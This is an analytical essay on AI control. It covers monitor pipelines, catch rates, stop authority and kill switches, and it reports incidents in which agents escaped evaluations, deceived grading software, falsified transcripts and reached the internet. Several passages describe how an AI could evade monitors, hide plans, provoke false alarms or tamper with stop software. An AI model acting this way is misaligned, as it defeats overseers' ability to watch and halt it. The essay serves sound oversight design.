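The XZ attacker was this patient. Jia Tan sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021 and added the backdoor in February 2024. The early contributions seem fine even in retrospect. There were some warning signs in between, such as emails from people who apparently existed nowhere else on the internet, pressing the original maintainer to share control. But the pattern became clear only after the backdoor was discovered.

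Human-speed watching can still work against a patient AI, because the AI usually needs more than time. To act decisively, it may need more chips, electricity, factories or robots, and getting these takes months and involves deliveries, building sites, power contracts and payments that people can check. Even if the AI behaves well in every conversation, watchers can count what it controls and ask who approved it, without having to judge its intentions.

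This reply is convincing for an AI that has to build up its resources in secret, but it fails in at least three situations:

- People give the AI what it needs. A company that trusts a well-behaved AI will offer it more chips, wider permissions and more customers. The build-up is visible, but it has approval and raises no alarm. Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils in much the same way.
- The decisive act needs few resources. A stolen copy can run on a small cluster, and an attack on computer networks can use other people's machines.
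- The preparation leaves no physical trace. An AI could plan without writing anything down, or hide weaknesses in the code it produces for its employer.

The most worrying case is the one where people give the AI resources, because it needs to do nothing more deceptive than good work. AI companies already have commercial reasons to give a useful system more to do.

If the preparation leaves no trace, the first act that watchers can observe is the decisive one, and they have only as long as that act takes, even if it follows years of good behaviour.

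Always-on controls remain useful here because they limit what even a trusted AI can do. A cap on outgoing data makes the final theft take weeks, however long the AI has waited. After the XZ discovery, Arch Linux, another version of the system, began building the software from its public source code, which lacked the script that inserted the backdoor. If it had always done so, that script would never have reached its users, whether or not anyone suspected Jia Tan.

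Faster detection would not solve the problem either. While the AI behaves well, an AI monitor that watches only its actions has as little to find as a person does. The monitor could gain time only by detecting an earlier sign, such as a plan in the AI's chain of thought.

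## Using AI monitors and what this delegates

AI monitors can take over from people when there is too much evidence to read or too little time to read it. How much people then rely on defensive AI depends on how well the monitors work and how many decisions people leave to them.

### From an agent's action to an alert

An AI monitor is usually a language model with instructions to look for misbehaviour. A typical system works as follows:

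1. The company's computers record what an agent does, such as the commands it runs and the files it edits, together with any chain of thought it writes.
2. The monitor reads this record and scores or flags anything suspicious.
3. A second check, often by another AI model, discards common kinds of false alarm.
4. Staff receive an alert or a summary, read some of the original records and decide what to do.

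Anthropic described such a system in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. For more than 90 percent of its employees, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produced. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. AI did most of the sorting, and a researcher then read summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript for every 500 flags.

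Some monitors check an action before it happens. OpenAI's coding product Codex has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which actions that need special permissions go to a second model that can block them or ask the user. Other monitors work offline and read the record afterwards. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says offline monitoring suits actions whose effects the company can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of catching the model.

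Only a live monitor, or an offline one that reads the record within minutes and pages someone, could trigger a network cut in time to stop the theft of the model's weights.

### OpenAI's programme after the Hugging Face breach

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents. But it acknowledges that it did not run these monitors on the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

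Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of its successor, Astra, OpenAI also requires monitoring for all other work with tools. It eventually aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning, single actions and sequences of actions for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

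OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the activity, which may be some time after the agent acts. Suppose the monitor takes ten minutes to flag a theft of weights, the notification takes the full 30, and the responder takes another 30 to assess the alert. Detection then takes 70 minutes. If copying the weights takes 4.4 hours, staff have more than three hours left to cut the network, but at ten gigabits per second the copy would have finished after 27 minutes.

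OpenAI's claim that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach rests on a hindsight test that the company ran on its own case, and there are reasons to discount it:

- For its review of past runs, OpenAI tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour it had already discovered. The deployed system may have benefited from this.
- The agents were easy to read. According to OpenAI, they were highly explicit in their chain of thought about their attempts to deceive the grading software.
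- OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate alongside the claim, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless sessions would have paged the team in the same week.
- METR and Redwood did not check the claim.

Detection ends when a responder is paged, but stopping the activity takes more time. In July, OpenAI took up to a day and a half to stop the test after the alert that led it to the agents. At that speed, a warning of little more than a day could still have come too late. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity when they cannot quickly rule out a real problem, which should shorten the response.

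The claim is still plausible. The agents had regained internet access more than three days before the breach, so the monitor could have taken two days to notice and still have done so more than a day before the breach.

### How many attacks the monitors catch

Published catch rates for Anthropic's monitors range from zero to 100 percent, depending on the attack. According to Axios, Anthropic reported in connection with Opus 4.6 that its monitoring caught 50 percent of malicious behaviour. Across ten trials of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time.

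If both statements describe the same test, the 50 percent matches the share of attacks that the monitor caught at least once in ten attempts. It cannot be the average over all 400 trials. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, which makes 80 catches, and caught 12 others between one and nine times each, which adds 12 to 108. The total is 92 to 188 catches, or 23 to 47 percent of trials. If the 50 percent is the share caught at least once, a monitor that checks each session only once would catch fewer than half of these attacks.

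Anthropic revised the report, and METR (2026) reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March. The original version gives much higher catch rates from what Anthropic calls an early pilot evaluation. The monitor caught 91 percent of 187 subtle simulated attacks, 98 to 100 percent in two smaller sets, and all five real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack. Older models generated some of this material, so it may have been easier to recognise. Anthropic also tested only the first model in the chain, and the filter that removes false alarms can also remove real ones.

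The Mythos Preview update has newer figures. Anthropic changed its main monitor to write out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, and compared the new version with the old one.

| Test | Earlier monitor | Newer monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks by a model that had written out its reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Hidden side tasks by a model that had not | 89% | 94% |
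| 69 cases in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden task on a Linux system | 70% | 93% |
| Attack strategies a METR researcher devised with moderate effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The same researcher's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged (lower is better) | 0.3% | 1% |

The newer monitor is better at almost everything, but it also flags more than three times as much ordinary traffic. A skilled person with inside knowledge could still get past it every time. When AI models generated the attacks, the monitor stopped them in 14 of 15 cases. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the monitor's most important weaknesses, and the model did not name the ones that most worried the company. The two results with AI models are reassuring about the models of April 2026, but they are weaker evidence about models that have improved since.

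The chance of catching a real attack is lower than any of these rates, because several things have to go right in a row. Suppose the system covers 80 percent of an agent's work, the monitor flags 90 percent of the attacks it reads, the filter keeps 80 percent of those, and the staff recognise 90 percent of what reaches them. These are invented figures, and each is respectable, but together they give

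0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52, or 52 percent.

Coverage is often the easiest of these to improve. In April, Anthropic's monitors covered most of its agents' work but left gaps that a sufficiently perceptive AI could in principle predict. By August, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive computer clusters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's later report.

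### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the widest outside review of these systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they monitored these models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

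It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The July incident roughly fits this. About 1,200 agents worked together for days while nobody was looking for them, but OpenAI connected them to the breach within about a day of the alert on 19 July.

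METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them. The most direct evidence is a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, in which the METR researcher who devised the attacks in the table acted in place of a misaligned model and got past the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attacks almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

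This makes the readability of a model's reasoning a large part of the case for AI monitors. It also means METR's assessment could go out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Each company could withdraw from the process without the public finding out and could redact its own information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. These conditions are more likely to have hidden weak monitoring than strong monitoring.

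### Evidence that people cannot read alone

Investigators already depend on AI to work out what other AIs have done. People could have read the message board from the Hugging Face incident in a few weeks, but not the transcripts. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, they would contain roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time.

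The investigators instead used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model that was itself under investigation.

METR reports the problems this caused. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the AI whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent wrote this up without making clear that it was malicious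 and deceptive.

The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They noticed no specific lie, but were not confident they would have noticed one. They checked what they could by hand, but still judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

Anthropic used its own models to help search its past tests for cases where a model had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The two-stage search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At a minute each, one person would need about 85 working years to review the flagged transcripts alone.

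However, these investigations took place after the event, and noticing a problem usually takes less evidence than reconstructing it. Fixed rules and caps on outgoing data can detect some problems without AI, and Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems.

It is harder to avoid using AI monitors when misbehaviour consists of permitted steps, as when a coding agent quietly weakens the software it is writing. The steps look normal until someone works out what they are for. Testing a model before release doesn't remove the need to watch for this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before giving the model to more of its staff, but that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored use. In a separate exercise,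 Anthropic trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked with the same memory file several times. The company's pre-release audit missed this model, but its monitoring caught it.

### Six levels of delegation

"Relying on defensive AI" can mean anything from reading an AI's alerts to letting it attack other computers, so it helps to separate the decisions people might hand over.

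| Level | What the AI does | What it could do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Marks sessions as suspicious | Stay silent about an attack |
| Ranking | Chooses which cases people see first, or at all | Leave a real alarm at the bottom of the list |
| Recommending | Proposes a response | Persuade staff that a shutdown is unnecessary |
| Stopping | Halts a session, a test or a whole site | Stop legitimate work |
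| Restoring | Decides when a system may start again | Let a dangerous AI back in |
| Striking back | Attacks the machines on which an escaped AI is running | Damage other people's systems or take control of them |

Anthropic's system already ranks transcripts as well as flagging them, since a person reads only a small fraction of those it flags. Ranking affects what people detect, because a flagged transcript that nobody reads has the same effect as one that was never flagged. METR's analysis agents had a similar influence, because they chose which passages the investigators read closely.

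Recommendations leave the decision with people only if people are willing to disagree. Anthropic's coding agent asks users to approve certain commands, but Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suspects that users stop being careful because they almost never see a malicious command. People could become just as careless about approving a monitor's recommendations after it has been right for a year.

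OpenAI's end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would delegate the decision to stop a system to the AI monitor. A monitor that can only stop systems cannot use that power to gain computers, money or copies of itself, and people can restart anything it stops by mistake. But it could do serious harm by stopping an essential service, such as software that a hospital depends on, so it should have this power only over systems that can be stopped safely.

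If a monitor restarts a system before an incident is over, the consequences may be irreversible. Restarting is also much less urgent than stopping, because a stopped system can stay stopped while people investigate. The need for speed is therefore a reason to automate stopping but not restarting.

Using an AI to strike back would restore most of the dependence on AI that physical controls are supposed to avoid. An AI that hunts escaped copies, like the programs Vermeer considered, needs to be good at breaking into computers and needs permission to act on other people's machines. If it were misaligned, its owners would have a second rogue AI to deal with. Cutting the power to a known site requires neither an AI with those hacking skills nor one with that permission, even if an AI raised the alarm.

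### Checking a monitor's silence

A monitor that only raises alarms holds little power. It doesn't control the switch, and a false alarm only takes up some staff time. People can also inspect every alarm, because each one points to a particular record. On this view, an AI monitor is much like a smoke detector, and using one hardly conflicts with the idea of a physical defence.

If staff read only what the monitor flags, they cannot tell whether the absence of an alarm means that nothing is wrong, that the monitor failed to recognise an attack, or that it is concealing one. Their decision to leave the power on then depends on the monitor, even though it has no formal authority over that decision.

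A lack of flags can mislead even when no AI is hostile, as a case at Anthropic shows. The case involved a filter for bioweapons content, not a misalignment monitor. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filter's blocking and its logging for outside contractors. Dangerous requests therefore left no flag for anyone to review. Anthropic had to go back to the raw conversations to find out what had happened. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to read them, and that model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

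To deal with this kind of failure, the monitor can send a regular signal that it is running and recording, and a tripwire can pause the agents whenever the signal stops, so that they don't keep working unwatched. This doesn't help if the monitor is running normally but misjudges what it reads.

That requires people to read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Their chance of finding misbehaviour grows with each session they read, just as the chance of finding a hidden data centre grows with each month of searching. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week in April, mostly ones that the system had picked out. If they read 50 random ones instead, and recognised misbehaviour whenever they saw it, they would have the following chances of finding it.

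| Share of unflagged sessions with misbehaviour | Found within a week | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.3% |

Human sampling can therefore reveal that a monitor routinely misses something, but it will almost never catch an individual theft. Its main use is to show whether the monitor can be trusted before people have to rely on it.

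People can also notice things that the AI misjudged in the cases it flagged. Anthropic tested an automated auditor, an AI that questions other models before release, on three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company. On its own, the auditor exposed only one of the three. It missed the evidence against the other two, which a person found by reading some of the transcripts that the AI had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

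### When the monitor shares the model's weaknesses

Companies often use one of their own models to monitor another. The two may have been trained on much of the same data with similar methods, so a trick that fools one may fool the other.

Running the same monitor repeatedly doesn't solve this. In the test that Axios describes, the monitor caught an average of at least 23 percent of attacks per trial. If the misses had been random, an attack would have escaped all ten trials about 7 percent of the time, so the monitor would have missed about three of the 40 attacks completely. It completely missed 20, because those attacks had something in common that it could not detect.

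A second monitor might detect what the first misses, and companies gain most from one that differs as much as possible from the first, such as a model from another developer. Companies would be reluctant to show confidential work to a competitor's model, though running the model on their own computers would help.

A more sinister possibility than a shared blind spot is collusion, where a monitor recognises an attack but keeps quiet because it shares the attacker's goals. This is less far-fetched after the July incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's agents joined other agents in work they knew was outside their task. Anthropic considers collusion unlikely among its own models. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they found by random sampling or other methods that did not depend on an AI's score. They saw few important misses and no sign that a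 model had tampered with scores. They also ran small tests in which a model could overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself, and observed nothing concerning. But another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic concedes that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

Developers can use a simpler model as the monitor, because an older or smaller model is less able to plan a deception of its own and its developer has had longer to study it. Anthropic does this to some extent, by having Opus 4.5 watch Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 watch Mythos Preview. However, a weaker model will understand less of what a stronger one is doing. Companies can reduce this problem by having the weaker model pass doubtful cases to people or check simple facts, such as whether an agent touched files outside its task.

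### Altered records and less readable reasoning

Even an honest and capable monitor can be wrong if someone has altered what it reads. METR and Redwood found small falsifications in the agents' transcripts, and acknowledge that more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI's agents also had administrator access to systems that held some of the evidence before OpenAI copied it. The investigators thought it unlikely that this had materially changed the message board's records, but could not rule it out.

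A second AI's independence doesn't help if it reads the same falsified record as the first. A separate record from a machine the agent cannot reach, such as a network meter, works better. If the agent's transcript shows no transfer but the meter shows a terabyte leaving the building, a fixed rule can raise the alarm without deciding which record is right.

The chain of thought is harder to verify, because no outside instrument can confirm what a model was thinking. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less readable, which weakens the evidence that METR considered so important in early 2026. The reduced readability is also awkward given OpenAI's own rules, under which it monitors models in Astra's class most widely.

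Monitors can still catch attacks when the reasoning becomes harder to read. In Anthropic's tests, the newer monitor caught 97 percent of hidden side tasks when the model had written out extended reasoning and 94 percent when it had not. For these attacks, the actions revealed nearly as much as the reasoning. But the METR researcher's best strategy defeated the same monitor almost every time when the monitor could not see the planning behind it. Less readable reasoning therefore probably matters little when the AI is careless, but a great deal when it plans its actions to look innocent.

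If models stop writing their plans in a form that others can follow, companies will also lose the warning those plans can give before a theft begins. They will need to cap outgoing data more tightly and cut network connections faster to make up for the lost time.

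## Deciding who may order the stop and testing that it comes in time

A company that has only minutes to cut a connection must decide beforehand who may cut it. When OpenAI's on-call staff wrongly advised on 27 June 2026 that there was no need to stop a test, the agents kept going because they were allowed to continue until someone decided to stop them. A company can avoid this by giving a person or an automatic system stop authority, the right to halt a system without asking anyone else.

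### Four ways to arrange a stop

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody answers the alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve the stop | The AI keeps running | The person may be asleep, unsure or reluctant |
| The system stops unless a person clears the alarm by a deadline | The AI stops at the deadline | The AI can act until then |
| The system stops at once and a person restarts it | The AI stops immediately | Every false alarm interrupts work |
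| The system stops at once and may take further defensive action | The AI stops and the defence carries on | The defence can do damage of its own |

Suppose an AI starts sending out a two-terabyte model on a Sunday evening. An alarm goes off ten minutes later, but nobody reads it until morning. A stop takes 35 seconds once something triggers it.

| Arrangement | Share of the model gone at 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
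|---|---|---|
| A person must approve | All of it | All of it |
| Stop after a 30-minute deadline | 15% | All of it |
| Stop at once | 4% | 40% |

The immediate stop succeeds on both connections because 40 percent of the weights don't make a working model. The deadline is good enough only on the slower connection.

Further defensive action can be fairly mild. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can apply it to a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. An automatic version could also lock out legitimate users, but people could soon restore their access. Attacking the computer that received a stolen copy of the model is much riskier.

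### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has expected the teams it pages to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff had needed a reason to stop the test.

The rule resembles a stop with a deadline, but a person still has to carry out the pause, so the AI keeps running if the responder sleeps through the page. In its August report, OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers within a short time, which would fix this problem. It was still developing automated shutdown in early September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

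These 30 minutes are added to the 30 that OpenAI allows for notifying staff, so an hour can pass between the monitor's flag and the pause even if everyone follows the rule. In that hour, a one-gigabit connection can carry 450 gigabytes, or nearly a quarter of the two-terabyte model.

### The stop that failed in September

In September 2026, soon after OpenAI introduced its new procedures, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

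The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" (quoted in NDTV, *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*). Staff eventually shut it down by hand. The agent had run for 2.5 hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

If those 2.5 hours began when the model reached the internet, a person started looking at the problem after 18 minutes, and stopping the run took another 132. Even if the 30 minutes began only with the review, the rule called for a pause after 48 minutes. Detection was fast this time, and most of the delay came from the response.

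A partly automatic stop can be slower than a manual one if people wait for the machine to act. They may also take its failure to act as a sign that the alarm isn't serious. The alert should therefore show whether the stop has taken effect, and the responder should have orders to stop the run by hand if it hasn't.

### What OpenAI has deployed since

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping AI work in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

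1. Each research job that uses an AI agent needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The job receives an identification number from Control Room.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request, and Control Room refuses all later requests for output.

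The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. Control Room is therefore a default-off control, similar to a chip licence that lapses after 35 seconds instead of several days, except that software enforces it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this protection already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models when the company announced the system, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

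OpenAI can now stop a job at once and let people decide afterwards whether to restart it, because a monitor can send the termination request itself. Neither Raj nor The Insider reports which alerts stop a job without a person's decision. If a person decides, notification and assessment may take up to an hour, about 100 times longer than the 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

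Control Room also leaves some programs running. CIOL notes that a research job can continue after it loses access to the model. If an agent has already started a simple program that copies files, that program needs no further model output, so the operators still have to cut the network. A stolen copy of the model on someone else's computer would run without Control Room's permission.

An AI might also tamper with the software that requests permission. This is a realistic concern because the agents in July gained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server. A network or power switch that the AI cannot reach is therefore still needed as a backup.

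### How stock markets stop and restart

Financial regulators have dealt for years with software that does damage within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described one case in its 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, one of Knight's eight servers was still running old code that kept sending orders to the market after it should have stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

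Before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once the losses had started, staff tried to repair the system while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked properly, which made the problem worse. Knight would have lost less if staff had disconnected all eight servers and looked for the cause afterwards.

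US exchanges also halt trading automatically, under rules approved by the SEC. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent it ends for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. The stock's main exchange then reopens trading with an auction.

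The rules settle when to stop and how to restart, so nobody has to argue about either during a market crash. AI companies could adopt similar rules, but without a fixed length for the pause. Fifteen minutes gives traders time to reconsider, but it doesn't make a misaligned AI any less misaligned. Operators should restart only when there is evidence that they understand what happened and have prevented it from happening again. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why, since the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

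### When to stop without asking anyone

An immediate stop is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, L the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is true, and C the cost of stopping if it is false. The system should stop automatically when

*p*L > (1 − *p*)C.

If *p* is 5 percent and a false stop costs $1 million, L must exceed $19 million. The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the alarm is.

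| Chance that the alarm is true | Loss from waiting that justifies an immediate stop if a false stop costs $10,000 | If a false stop costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.99 million | $999 million |
| 1% | $990,000 | $99 million |
| 5% | $190,000 | $19 million |
| 50% | $10,000 | $1 million |

L includes only the damage that the delay adds. Behind a cap of 10 megabits per second, a thief gains 4.5 gigabytes from an hour's delay, about 0.2 percent of the two-terabyte model. L is then close to zero, so the company can ask a person before ordering the stop. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief could take the whole model in the same hour. An alarm that justifies only a phone call at the slower site can therefore justify an automatic stop at the faster one.

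A second, independent check also helps. In the earlier example of a company with a million AI sessions a day, such a check raised the share of true alarms from about one in 1,000 to about half. If a false stop costs $1 million, the loss that a true stop must prevent to make stopping on an alarm worthwhile falls from about $1 billion to about $1 million.

C may be smaller than companies fear, because other work can use the idle chips. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent within a week. Other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If a pause idles $200,000 worth of computing and other work absorbs 85 percent of it, the pause wastes $30,000. With *p* at 5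 percent, the required loss falls from $3.8 million to $570,000. But a sudden stop at night would probably leave more chips idle than this planned change did, and the figures don't include the cost of delaying Astra.

The rule is least helpful when L is too large to price, for example because an escape could kill many people. A company following it would then order a stop at almost any alarm, and would soon be tempted to switch the alarms off. The company can avoid this by matching the stop to the evidence. It might pause one job after a weak alarm, which would disrupt little, and shut down the site only after a strong one.

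### False alarms that someone provokes

In the calculation, *p* is fixed, but an opponent can lower it by setting off false alarms. A hacker might do this to disrupt the company, and a misaligned AI might do it to make staff distrust the alarm. If each false stop costs $50,000 and an AI causes 20 a day, the company loses $1 million a day. Its managers will want to raise the threshold or turn off the automatic stop, and once they do, the AI can start the real theft.

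One remedy is to stop only the job that set off the alarm, so an agent that provokes an alarm loses its own run. This works only if operators know which job was responsible. Before July, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential for the package server, which could make it hard to tell one agent's actions from another's. A company could also require people outside the affected project to approve any change to the threshold during a series of alarms.

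Stopping when the control system fails creates another way to sabotage the research, because anyone who can crash Control Room can halt the work that depends on it. An AI that wants to escape gains little from this because it is stopped too, but a competitor might gain a lot.

### Systems that are dangerous to switch off

Some systems are unsafe to switch off. If an AI helps to balance an electricity grid, an abrupt stop could cause a blackout, so C includes harm to people with no connection to the AI company. Under the decision rule, an automatic stop may then be the wrong choice even when the alarm is probably true.

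The operator can lower C before it deploys the AI by preparing a backup, such as conventional control software with trained staff. It then has to practise the handover, because people who haven't run the grid by hand for two years may no longer be able to. Reactor designers also plan for a safe shutdown from the start.

Machines that move or heat things also need a final action that leaves everything safe when they are stopped. If a kitchen robot is stopped after putting a pan on a lit stove, the stove stays on. A simple, separate controller should turn it off, because the operators no longer trust the AI to do so. If nobody can design a safe way to stop an AI during a particular job, the operator should not give it that job, because an alarm would be of little use.

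### Why a warning alone changes nothing

A monitor affects what an AI does only if its warnings lead to a stop. Bouke shows this with a model in which an agent repeatedly attempts a task. On each attempt, the agent may finish properly, stop voluntarily, escape its limits or be halted by a monitor. Otherwise it tries again.

The danger is greatest when the task is impossible. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent such a task. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. According to OpenAI, the agent searched for a solution for a long time and then tried to reach the internet by attacking the package server.

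Let *e*, *g* and *d* be the chances on each attempt that the agent escapes, stops voluntarily or has to stop because a monitor intervenes. It can never finish the task, so with unlimited attempts one of these three things eventually happens. The chance that it is an escape is

*e* / (*e* + *g* + *d*).

With *e* and *g* both at 0.01, the result depends on *d* as follows.

| Chance of a forced stop on each attempt (*d*) | Long-run chance of escape |
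|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 20% |
| 0.08 | 10% |

A monitor that only observes leaves *d* at zero, so the chance of escape stays at 50 percent however much the monitor sees.

Making it easier for the agent to give up also helps, because this raises *g*. Bouke cites a test with impossible programming tasks in which an option to abort reduced cheating from 54 to 9 percent. If the abort command is broken, as it was for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, *g* falls to zero. An agent that keeps trying will then eventually escape unless something forces it to stop.

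A limit on the number of attempts needs no detection at all. If *h* is the sum of *e*, *g* and *d*, the chance of escape within K attempts is

(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

With a limit of ten attempts and no monitor, this is about 9 percent, slightly better than the 10 percent with the monitor and unlimited attempts. Using both the limit and the monitor lowers it to 6.5 percent.

Large groups of agents are much harder to contain. If 50 agents work independently and each makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one escapes is about 97 percent, even with the monitor. If the first forced stop halts the whole group, the chance falls to at most *e* / (*e* + *d*), or 11 percent, provided the agents make their attempts one after another. This is a strong argument for stopping an entire run when one agent misbehaves. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt all evaluations of a given type.

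These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Real chances change as agents learn, and an AI that hides well lowers *d*. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations and found that none reported all the data needed to estimate the model.

### Naming the people who may stop an AI

Published safety frameworks contain little about who may order a stop. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they used to build their model company do not name anyone with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an AI's work. One named party may expand an AI's use before an audit is complete, but nobody has the matching power to reduce it.

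Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have assigned these powers internally without publishing them. But after the breach, OpenAI set out to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify others and approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were also unclear inside the company. OpenAI already had an internal safety group that makes recommendations to its leadership and a board committee that oversees safety, but neither body's role establishes who may stop a test overnight.

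A company could divide the powers according to how urgent each decision is and how easily people can reverse it.

| Decision | Who could make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one job | The monitor or any responder on duty | Cheap and easy to reverse |
| Cut a site's outgoing connections | An automatic rule or any responder on duty | Urgent if weights are leaving |
| Cut a site's power | A named manager on duty, with a deputy | More disruptive, but still urgent |
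| Restart | People outside the affected project | Can wait, and a mistake may be irreversible |

The responder also needs protection from blame. If a manager can punish an engineer for a false alarm, the engineer will be tempted to ask for permission before ordering a stop, and then won't have the authority to order it in practice.

Governments have some authority of their own, but it takes effect slowly. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose AI model withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, according to The Next Web (2026). Removing a product from the market doesn't stop an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

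The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill was still in committee on 26 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

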